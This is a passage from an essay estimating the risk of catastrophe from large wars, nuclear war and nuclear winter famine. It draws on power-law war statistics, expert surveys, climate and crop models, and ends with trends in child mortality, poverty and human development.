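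Even so, 244,600 deaths is about 0.003% of humanity, and a catastrophe would have to kill more than 3,000 times as many people. The table shows how close some much larger wars came to that scale. Its death and population figures come from *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015).

| War | Deaths (middle estimate) | World population | Share killed |
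|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15.4 million | 1.78 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 2.31 billion | 3.2% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5.4% |
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 19% |

Estimates for the Second World War run from 48 million to 85 million deaths, or 2.1–3.7% of humanity. Figures for earlier wars are much less reliable. Historians long based the toll of the An Lushan rebellion on a fall in the population recorded in the Chinese tax census, but a shortage of tax collectors may explain part of that fall. The Three Kingdoms wars killed more than 10% of humanity, but they lasted about sixty years, so they would not have counted under the five-year limit in the 2022 tournament.

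### Whether war is declining

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of every kind, from murder to war between states, has been declining for a long time. Whether war has declined depends largely on whether one counts total deaths or deaths as a share of the population. Pinker used the share, which would have fallen steeply even if the number of war deaths had stayed steady, because the world's population has grown so fast. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, a sceptic of Pinker's argument, accepts in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* that a person's chance of dying in a war has fallen. That chance can fall even if large wars start as often as before.

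Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, object that the quiet period since 1945 is too short to show much. They collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously, so we should expect several decades without one even if nothing has changed. But they also say that the data are no evidence against a structural change, which leaves open the possibility that war has declined.

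Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the same question with the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. A quarter of them were large, which he defined as at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the wars' dates but gave each war a number of battle deaths drawn at random from the historical record, and repeated this many times. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reports that 62% of these artificial histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

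The slower postwar rate of large wars would have to continue for another 100–140 years before it could be distinguished from chance, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

There have been so few large wars that the test would probably miss a moderate improvement, so its result doesn't prove, as some claim, that the danger is the same as ever. Clauset says that a change may have happened but can't have been dramatic. He also cites good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely. Europe may have become safer while wars grew more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would leave the world total roughly the same.

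The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a stronger case against a decline in war in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the rate at which states started conflicts, leaving aside the two world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller found no long-term fall in how deadly wars are. He thought international orders, such as the Western alliance after 1945, keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely.

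Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts most of this but ends on a hopeful note. When he wrote, there had arguably been no war between states for 17 years, the longest such gap since before Napoleon. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neither the 17 years nor the invasion is enough to show whether war is in long-run decline. A forecaster would do best to start from the historical rate of large wars and lower it only modestly to account for the eight decades without a world war.

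### Why a few wars are so much larger than the rest

The median war in Clauset's data killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Most things people measure don't vary this much. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a similar pattern, with the average unchanged, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

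The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the share of wars with at least *x* deaths is

(*x* / *m*)<sup>−(*α* − 1)</sup>,

where the exponent *α* sets how quickly larger wars become rarer. Clauset's best fit is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. A war ten times deadlier is therefore 10<sup>−0.53</sup>, or about 30%, as likely. The same ratio applies at every size above the minimum. Of the wars that kill at least 100,000 people in battle, about 30% should kill a million, and about 30% of those should kill ten million.

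*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the pattern. It compares each year's battle deaths with the next year's in conflicts since 1946. Deaths usually stayed at a similar level, but they occasionally rose tenfold or even a hundredfold, and falls of that size were about as common. A war that happens to escalate several times in a row becomes enormous. When the researchers left escalation out of their model, it failed to produce wars as large as the real ones.

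Civil wars tended to de-escalate after becoming very deadly, but wars between states showed no such tendency. The evidence is limited, because only 18 of the interstate wars in the data lasted more than a year. If the difference is real, the rise from two to eight conflicts between states matters more for the risk of catastrophe than the rise from 61 to 65 conflicts overall.

Braumoeller also argued that the largest wars have ordinary origins. Leaders who don't want to lose make a series of decisions that each look reasonable, and sometimes those decisions lead to a world war. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of humanity, if states go on fighting about 50 wars a century, or roughly a 0.3% chance for each war. Clauset's exponent gives about a 19% chance per century of a war with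 70 million battle deaths.

### Extrapolating to a tenth of humanity

Clauset's figures also allow a rough estimate of the chance of a full catastrophe. Wars above his minimum size began about 0.28 times a year, so about 21 should begin in 75 years. With an exponent of 1.53, about 0.21% of these would kill at least 800 million people in battle. The expected number of such wars is 0.044, and the chance of at least one is 4.3%.

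| Exponent | A war ten times deadlier is this likely | Chance of 800 million battle deaths within 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.46 (one standard error lower) | 35% | 9.5% |
| 1.53 (Clauset's best fit) | 30% | 4.3% |
| 1.60 (one standard error higher) | 25% | 1.9% |
| 1.67 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 22% | 0.9% |

The last row is only a sensitivity test, because Cirillo and Taleb fitted their exponent to different data, which include civil wars and civilian deaths. Even across the narrow range of exponents in the table, the result changes by a factor of ten.

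The estimate also depends on which deaths are counted. A catastrophe's death toll includes civilians, and total deaths in the Second World War were about four times the deaths in battle. At that ratio, a war with only about 180 million battle deaths would kill a tenth of humanity, and the chance of such a war, using Clauset's exponent, rises from 4.3% to about 9%.

These calculations also extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Eight hundred million battle deaths is 48 times the toll of the largest war in the data, and far more people than have ever served in the world's armies at one time. A power law has no upper limit, but one that fits the smaller wars well may not hold at that size. The odds might drop below the curve well before wars get that large, because armies run out of soldiers and governments surrender. Or nuclear weapons could flatten the curve, making very large wars more likely,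 since they can kill as many people in an afternoon as armies used to kill in years.

Clauset did a similar calculation for a war with a billion battle deaths and got a median wait of 1,339 years. The simple formula above gives about 1,320. In Nautilus, he warns that nobody should use such a figure as a prediction. He also thinks the war record can't always have followed this pattern, because human history would then probably contain a war of that size. The power law is good evidence that the next war could be far worse than the last, but we can't use it to tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

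### Counting nuclear close calls

There is no record of nuclear wars to extrapolate from. The United States used two nuclear bombs against Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. One substitute is to count the times a nuclear war might have started. The Lancet Commission found records of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams.

Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is one every three years. The probability of nuclear war depends on this rate and on how often a close call leads to war. If close calls continue at this rate and one in a thousand leads to nuclear war, the chance of a war within 75 years is 2.5%. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 22%, and if one in twenty does, it is 72%.

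That all 21 ended safely does little to narrow this down. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been about one in three. The record is good evidence only against much higher figures. At 20% each, the chance of 21 safe endings would have been less than 1%.

The number of close calls is also uncertain, because governments keep many of them secret and historians disagree about which events qualify. A false alarm that officers dismissed within minutes is hardly comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. A long list of close calls may mean that the world was repeatedly lucky, or that the safeguards worked every time. The 22 accidents belong in a separate calculation, since a bomb that falls from a damaged aircraft might kill many people without starting a war.

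### Building a fault tree

Analysts can also break a nuclear war down into smaller failures, as engineers did with reactor accidents. They build a fault tree by starting with the disaster and working backwards to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen, as Carlsmith did for AI, and add the probabilities of routes that would each be enough to cause the war, if those routes are rare and don't overlap.

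Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a model of this kind for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. It starts with false alarms in early-warning systems, then accounts for whether an alarm comes during a crisis and whether leaders respond by launching missiles.

Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches a country's leaders once every five years, and a tenth of these alarms come during a crisis. If leaders would launch in response to 2% of the alarms in a crisis, the annual chance of a launch from those alarms is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they would launch in response to only one in ten thousand of the other alarms, those add less than 0.002%. In this example, nearly all the danger comes from alarms during crises, which is useful to know even if every number is wrong by a factor of three.

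The failures may not be independent, which is the main weakness of this estimate. In a crisis, forces move more and operators are more nervous watching their screens, so false alarms may become more frequent when leaders are most ready to believe them. If half the alarms came during crises instead of a tenth, the hazard would be 0.2% a year, and the probability over 75 years would rise from about 3% to 14%. A fault tree for false alarms also leaves out other routes to nuclear war, such as a president who decides to use a nuclear weapon because he is losing a conventional war.

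### What nuclear specialists expect

Forecasters can consider all these routes at once. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters, and 10% in a sample of the American public. The typical specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

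If the risk stays constant, a 5% chance over twenty years is about 0.26% a year, or 17% over 75 years. The superforecasters' 1% comes to about 4% over 75 years. Both figures are for 10 million deaths, while a catastrophe requires 800 million. Famine would largely determine how many of these wars reached that threshold.

The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. A war that kills at least 10 million people has to be more likely than one that kills 800 million, and a forecast period five years shorter can't explain the lower estimate. The groups probably contained different people, and some may have changed their minds, but the discrepancy is another sign that such small probabilities aren't accurate to within a factor of two.

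Earlier surveys asked about different events and mostly got higher answers. In 1997, 11 nuclear specialists gave a median estimate of a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No such attack happened in those ten years, but the experts had considered that the most likely outcome, so it is very weak evidence against their estimate.

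The 2024 survey is most informative about what would change the risk:

| Event | Specialists' probability | Effect on the risk of 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Violent conflict between Russia and NATO | 5% | Triples it |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | Roughly doubles it |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | Raises it by half |
| North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | no figure | None |
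| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident, outside a test | no figure | None |

The last row suggests that the specialists wouldn't put much weight on the commission's 22 accidents. They saw conflict between hostile countries as the main danger and divided the risk fairly evenly among five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

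Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. People who work in nuclear policy may also worry about nuclear war more than others do, and the AI surveys have a similar problem. But unlike most AI specialists, the participants could draw on eighty years of nuclear crises.

### What has changed since the survey

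Several things that worried the participants have since happened. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, as Ord had expected. Without the treaty, each side is less sure of what the other is building, and if stockpiles grow, a war would probably be worse. Its end doesn't make a war more likely on any particular day, since both countries could already destroy each other.

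Two of the five rivalries also led to open fighting in 2025, one between India and Pakistan and the other between Iran and Israel. Uppsala University counts both among that year's eight conflicts between states. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and most analysts believe Israel does. Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's nuclear bombers in June 2025 could also have escalated.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these conflicts. Optimists can fairly say that deterrence held under more strain than it had faced in decades. However, the close calls show that a few conflicts that ended without nuclear use are weak evidence that deterrence will keep holding. The specialists would probably give a figure somewhat above 5% today, though nobody has run a comparable survey since.

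### Warming as a cause of war

In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts who had disagreed in print about whether climate causes war. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They agreed that other causes mattered much more, especially poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C.

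The estimates concern conflicts within countries. These killed fewer people on average than wars between states, and in Clauset and colleagues' data they tended to calm down once they became very deadly. Even a large increase in such conflicts might therefore add little to the chance that a war kills a tenth of humanity. The experts were also extrapolating, because nobody has seen how states behave in a world 4°C warmer.

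Warming would be more dangerous if it worsened a dispute between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan both depend on rivers fed partly by Himalayan snow and ice. In April 2025, India suspended the treaty under which they share the water of the Indus, two weeks before the fighting began. India was responding to the killing of 26 people by gunmen in Kashmir rather than to a drought, which fits the experts' general view that climate adds pressure to conflicts with other causes.

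### AI in nuclear command and early warning

Armed forces could use AI in nuclear systems without letting it launch weapons, for example to interpret radar and satellite data. The case for doing so is that leaders might have only minutes to respond to an attack, and better software could filter out false alarms and give them more time.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles than the handful on his screen. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An AI system might have made the same judgement, but its developers would have had no real nuclear attacks to train it on, and so no good way to know in advance whether it would.

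Even a very accurate system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it detects every attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Halving the number of false alarms would raise this to about one in fifty, so leaders should still assume that an alarm is probably false. But after years of reliable service, they might trust the system too much to doubt it. In the fault tree, AI could then reduce false alarms but increase the chance that leaders act on one.

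AI might also weaken deterrence by helping to find submarines, which carry the nuclear weapons that are hardest to destroy in a surprise attack. A country that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to fire first. But the median participant in the 2024 survey didn't think more detectable submarines would change the risk, perhaps because the largest powers would still have other weapons to retaliate with.

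In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a statement rather than a treaty, didn't include Russia, and doesn't cover software that only advises the person who decides. The specialists in the survey favoured "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state would check its own systems, possibly including early-warning software, for ways a weapon might be used by mistake. They thought these reviews would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth, but gave them only a 15% chance of happening.

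## Simulations of nuclear winter and famine

The death toll of a large nuclear war would depend mainly on how much food the world could still grow and share afterwards. No war on that scale has happened, so researchers use computers to simulate the fires, climate and harvests.

### From burning cities to famine

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows starts more fires, for instance by breaking gas pipes, though it can also blow some flames out. If enough of the city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side and carries soot upwards.

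What happens next depends on how high the soot goes. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 11 kilometres above Hamburg and 16 to 19 kilometres above India and Pakistan, lies above the rain. Soot that stops a little short of it may still get there. Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, explain that sunlight heats the dark smoke, which makes it rise further. If *M*<sub>0</sub> is the amount of soot at the start, the amount left after *t* years is roughly

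*M* = *M*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>,

where *τ* measures how slowly the soot falls out. In one simulation *τ* was 8.4 years, so 55% of the soot would remain after five years and 30% after ten.

The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools within weeks, while the oceans cool more slowly and stay cold for longer. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. The soot also heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the destruction of ozone and lets more ultraviolet light through. Even a drop of one or two degrees can bring frosts that shorten the growing season by weeks. Countries with grain to spare would then probably stop exporting it, as several did on a much smaller scale during the rice crisis of 2007–2008.

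### Six wars and their famines

ÓhÉigeartaigh's figure of more than two billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues. They used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. From these changes, they estimated harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat with a crop model, and the wild catch at sea with a fishery model. They assumed that harvests of other crops would shrink by the average proportion for those four, then used food records from 2010 to work out how many calories each country would have.

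| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
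| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The last column assumes that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing. International trade in food has stopped, the world has eaten its stores in the first year, and people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals. If they also ate everything that households now throw away, the largest war would still leave 5.08 billion people without food. (The last two columns can't simply be added, because the famine figures don't subtract the people whom the bombs have already killed.)

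In the smallest case, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and the crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since worldwide records began in 1961. In the largest, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and the calorie loss reaches about 90%. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder during the last ice age than it is now.

The study covers 6.7 billion people, so a war would have to kill 670 million, or 10% of them, to count as a catastrophe. Direct deaths don't reach this threshold in any of the six wars, although fallout and the breakdown of medical care would cause more deaths. When deaths from famine are included, every war except the smallest passes it. The Lancet Commission's estimate of 133 million deaths is far lower because it accounts for the chance that no nuclear war happens.

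Much of the famine would occur far from the fighting. In the case with 27 million tonnes of soot, Russia loses 81% of its food calories and China 60%, but India's supply hardly changes, because cooling does less damage to farms in warm countries. The calculation leaves out direct bomb damage to India's farms, roads and ports.

The death tolls also depend heavily on the assumption that trade stops. Xia and colleagues calculated that if countries shared all the food equally, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war without any change in diet. A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people without trade, but with equal sharing the world could in principle feed everybody if it wasted nothing and people ate all the grain now grown for animals. Equal sharing is a lot to expect, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when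 there was plenty of food. Still, the estimated death tolls for a war between India and Pakistan are partly forecasts of how governments would behave. After the largest war, sharing would not be enough without new sources of food.

Xia and colleagues used one model of each kind, and ran the climate model only once for each war larger than the smallest. Researchers built most crop models for today's climate or a warmer one, not for sudden cold. The study also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, which would make the famine worse, and farmers switching to hardier crops, which would make it milder.

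### The dispute over soot

All these figures start from an assumed amount of soot in the upper atmosphere, and researchers disagree about whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two teams that studied the same war, in which each country explodes 50 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Michael Mills, Brian Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues relied on estimates of the fuel in each city based on its population density. They put five million tonnes of soot into their climate model at a height of 9 to 13.5 kilometres. In the model, average global temperatures fell to their lowest in a thousand years, and the effects lasted for more than a decade.

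In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fire instead of assuming its result. They report that the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above weather systems. Most stayed below nine kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. The cooling was slight and lasted no more than five years.

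Both teams used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues ran it with the other team's soot amount and height, they got a similar amount of cooling. So the teams disagree mainly about how a city burns rather than what soot does in the stratosphere.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was too weak to be the worst case. The simulation was based on a suburb of Atlanta, with 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the target area, while a firestorm needs about 4. It covered only 40 minutes, although the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which can push smoke much higher. Large forest fires in British Columbia sent smoke into the stratosphere this way in 2017.

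In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues reran the simulation with more fuel. Increasing the fuel from about 1 to 4 grams roughly doubled the soot, but increasing it to 72 grams raised the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They added that they had assumed all the burned carbon became soot, which probably overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. They accepted that the heat from clouds needed more work, but noted that clouds also produce rain, which removes soot. Their main argument was that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which a blast would turn into rubble that burns poorly.

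A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), falls between the two. It combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a climate model. In the simulations, fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Fires in suburbs had little or no effect. The disturbance lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

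This is probably the best guide for now. An Atlanta suburb is a poor substitute for central Karachi or Mumbai, but an estimate based on population density may count a lot of material that would be buried under concrete. The forest fires support the idea that sunlight can lift smoke into the stratosphere, but they put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest simulated war. The Los Alamos study is also of little use for predicting the effects of a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve far more cities and larger bombs.

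Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have not. He thinks this is partly because of their interests, since a first strike looks much less attractive if its smoke would starve the attacker. However, Wagman and colleagues worked at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, and still found substantial cooling when dense cities burn. Another complaint is that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code to check the results. Many of the famine studies that assume severe cooling also rely on climate data from the same small group of researchers.

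### What official reviews have added

At the request of Congress, the US National Academies published an independent assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. It reviews existing research without new modelling and does not cover radioactive fallout. The committee did not take a side in the dispute over soot. The report traces the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society and finds that uncertainty builds up along the way. If four steps in a row could each be wrong by a factor of two, for example, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of sixteen in either direction. The committee considered the uncertainty greatest about the fires and how people would respond.

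The committee also proposed that future studies model smaller wars, with 2,000, 400 or 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. It noted that some earlier researchers had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half was more likely. Xia and colleagues' largest war uses 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as the committee's largest scenario, so their estimate of 5.34 billion deaths is closer to a worst case than to a typical result of a war between the United States and Russia. The committee's main recommendation was that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

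In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to review the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first such review since 1988. The panel is due to report in 2027. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, says 144 countries voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the panel's budget as extremely tight. One member is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Dubey was one of the researchers who replied to Robock in 2019, so the panel will hear the sceptical case directly. The panel is also studying "cascading" effects, such as supply chains failing in countries that no bomb has hit, as Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reports.

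### Why billions of deaths would not be extinction

In the worst case in Xia and colleagues' study, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough food to live on at the end of the second year. Australia and New Zealand suffer less than most countries, and Australia does unusually well. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of Australia's calories, and its simulated wheat harvests rise or fall only slightly, partly because the country is already warm. Both countries would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees. The sea cools less than the land, but the growth of plankton, on which fish ultimately depend, still falls by 37% in the worst case. Fish provide too few calories to replace the world's crops, but they could keep some coastal communities alive.

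As people die, each survivor has more food. The world stores enough food to feed everyone for roughly three-quarters of a year, which would feed 1% of the population for 75 years if none of it spoiled. Much of it would spoil, and people would fight over the rest, but the worst of the cold would last only about a decade.

People could also make food in ways that need less sunlight or warmth. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, Jehn (2026) describes several of these "resilient foods", including seaweed, vegetables from simple greenhouses, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Farmers could move hardy crops to places that are still warm enough. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Pham and colleagues (2022) worked out balanced diets from such foods for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. Jehn also cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues, which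 found that continued trade, food aid and very fast adaptation might prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths.

That result is optimistic. Jehn works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops these foods and so has a reason to emphasise their promise. Most of the evidence comes from models, and researchers have only recently begun growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter light. Factories would have to switch to food production within months, possibly without reliable electricity or imported parts. Jehn accepts that cooperation would be the hardest problem, and that almost nobody has studied how to keep trade going after a nuclear war. Resilient foods are therefore only a weak reason to expect few deaths. They are a stronger reason to expect some survivors, because a single well-organised region could use them on its own.

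The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, or about one in 1.6 million of those now alive. For nuclear winter to cause this, farming in the south, coastal fishing, food stores and every attempt at resilient food would have to fail within the same few years, or violence, disease and fallout would have to kill those who survived the hunger. Bigger arsenals might not make this much more likely, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra light. The later decades are harder to judge because most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years. The National Academies mention that extra snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold for much longer. A long cold period would still leave people alive in the warmest places but make it harder for them to rebuild.

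## The record of human development and what it predicts

People who expect human development to continue can start from two centuries of records, an advantage over those who model nuclear winter. In 1800 more than two in five newborns died before the age of five, according to Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*. By 2024 the figure was one in 27, the lowest rate ever. Other measures have improved about as much. In the table, the life expectancy figures come from the historian James Riley and the United Nations, the poverty figures from the economic historian Michail Moatsos and the World Bank, the literacy figures from the OECD and UNESCO, and the disaster figures from the EM-DAT database.

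| Measure | Earliest estimate | Twentieth century | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | more than 2 in 5 (1800) | nearly 1 in 4 (1950) | 1 in 27 (2024) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years (1800) | about 46 years (1950) | about 73 years (2024) |
| People in extreme poverty | about three-quarters (1820) | over 40% (1990) | about 10% (2025) |
| Adults who can read and write | about 12% (1820) | just over half (1950) | about 88% (2024) |
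| Deaths a year from natural disasters | over 500,000 (1920s) | about 200,000 (1950s) | about 50,000 (2010s) |

The nineteenth-century figures are reconstructed from patchy records, but no plausible error could reverse the trends. The rows for life expectancy and child mortality also overlap. The many deaths in childhood pulled life expectancy down to 29, so the figure doesn't mean that most adults died at that age. Much of the later rise in life expectancy therefore reflects the fall in child mortality, which has its own row.

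The figures for disasters understate the improvement, because the world's population nearly quadrupled between the 1920s and the 2010s. The average person's chance of dying in a disaster fell by more than 95% over that period. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. When Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh and India in 2020, the authorities had moved more than two million people to safety, and about 130 died. The storms differed, but warnings and shelters clearly saved many lives.

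The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day, adjusted for local prices. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised that amount from $2.15 to $3.00. Together with new price and survey data, this moved the estimate for 2022 from 9.0% of humanity to 10.5%, according to an announcement that Human Progress quotes. Our World in Data (2025) points out that the change added 125 million people to the count without making anybody poorer. A chart that joined the old figures to the new ones would therefore show a false rise in poverty.

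The news site Nukta reports that about 808 million people are extremely poor by the new standard, over 1.5 billion fewer than 35 years ago, but that progress has slowed sharply in the past decade. In China, almost 800 million people escaped extreme poverty over four decades, measured by an older, lower poverty line. China can't repeat that, so future progress depends mostly on countries that have grown more slowly.

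### Recent setbacks

The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted several of these trends. The WHO estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Life expectancy fell by 1.8 years, to its 2012 level. The number of child deaths kept falling, though more slowly, according to Michigan Public (2025). The pandemic killed about 0.2% of humanity in those two years, less than a fiftieth of the death toll that counts as a catastrophe.

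The recovery has been weak. The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income into a score from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At that pace, the world average will reach the "very high" level around 2060 instead of 2030. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) adds that expected years of schooling have fallen in nearly a third of countries, even though the world economy is growing at its usual rate. The number of people in multidimensional poverty, who lack several basics such as schooling or clean water, has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

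The date of 2060 is an extrapolation too, and a bold one, because it assumes that one year's pace will last for 35 years. A rise of 0.001 a year until 2060 adds up to 0.035, which would take seven years at the old pace. UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, spoke of "losing one full generation" of development, according to The Week's *Human development is falling decades behind* (2026), but that will happen only if the slowdown persists. It may well persist, since UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025) had already projected the smallest rise since 1990, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021.

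The fall in child mortality slowed before the pandemic. Since 2015 its pace has dropped by more than 60%, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). A growing share of the remaining deaths occurs in places where they are hardest to prevent. Sub-Saharan Africa's share of deaths among people under 25 rose from 38% in 2000 to 54% in 2024, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026).

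Then in 2025 the United States and other rich countries cut their health aid, which fell by 26.9% in a year according to a Gates Foundation estimate reported by GeekWire. The foundation's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025) uses a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. In the model, 4.6 million children under five died in 2024, and the number rose by just over 200,000 in 2025. If the cuts last or get worse, another 12 million to 16 million children could die over the next twenty years. That is an average of 600,000 to 800,000 a year, or roughly an eighth of the fall in annual deaths since 2000, when about ten million children died.

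The increase in 2025 was a projection, based on the cuts that donors had announced by 17 October of that year, though some news coverage described it as having already happened. The projected increase is also smaller than the gap between two estimates for 2024, because the UN's own figure, in UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), is 4.9 million. This doesn't refute the projection, since a consistent method can detect a change even if its total is somewhat off. Brooke Nichols, a health researcher who was not involved, told Michigan Public that the method looked sound. More recent projections, which Parrou and Kraus cite, show child mortality still declining, but barely.

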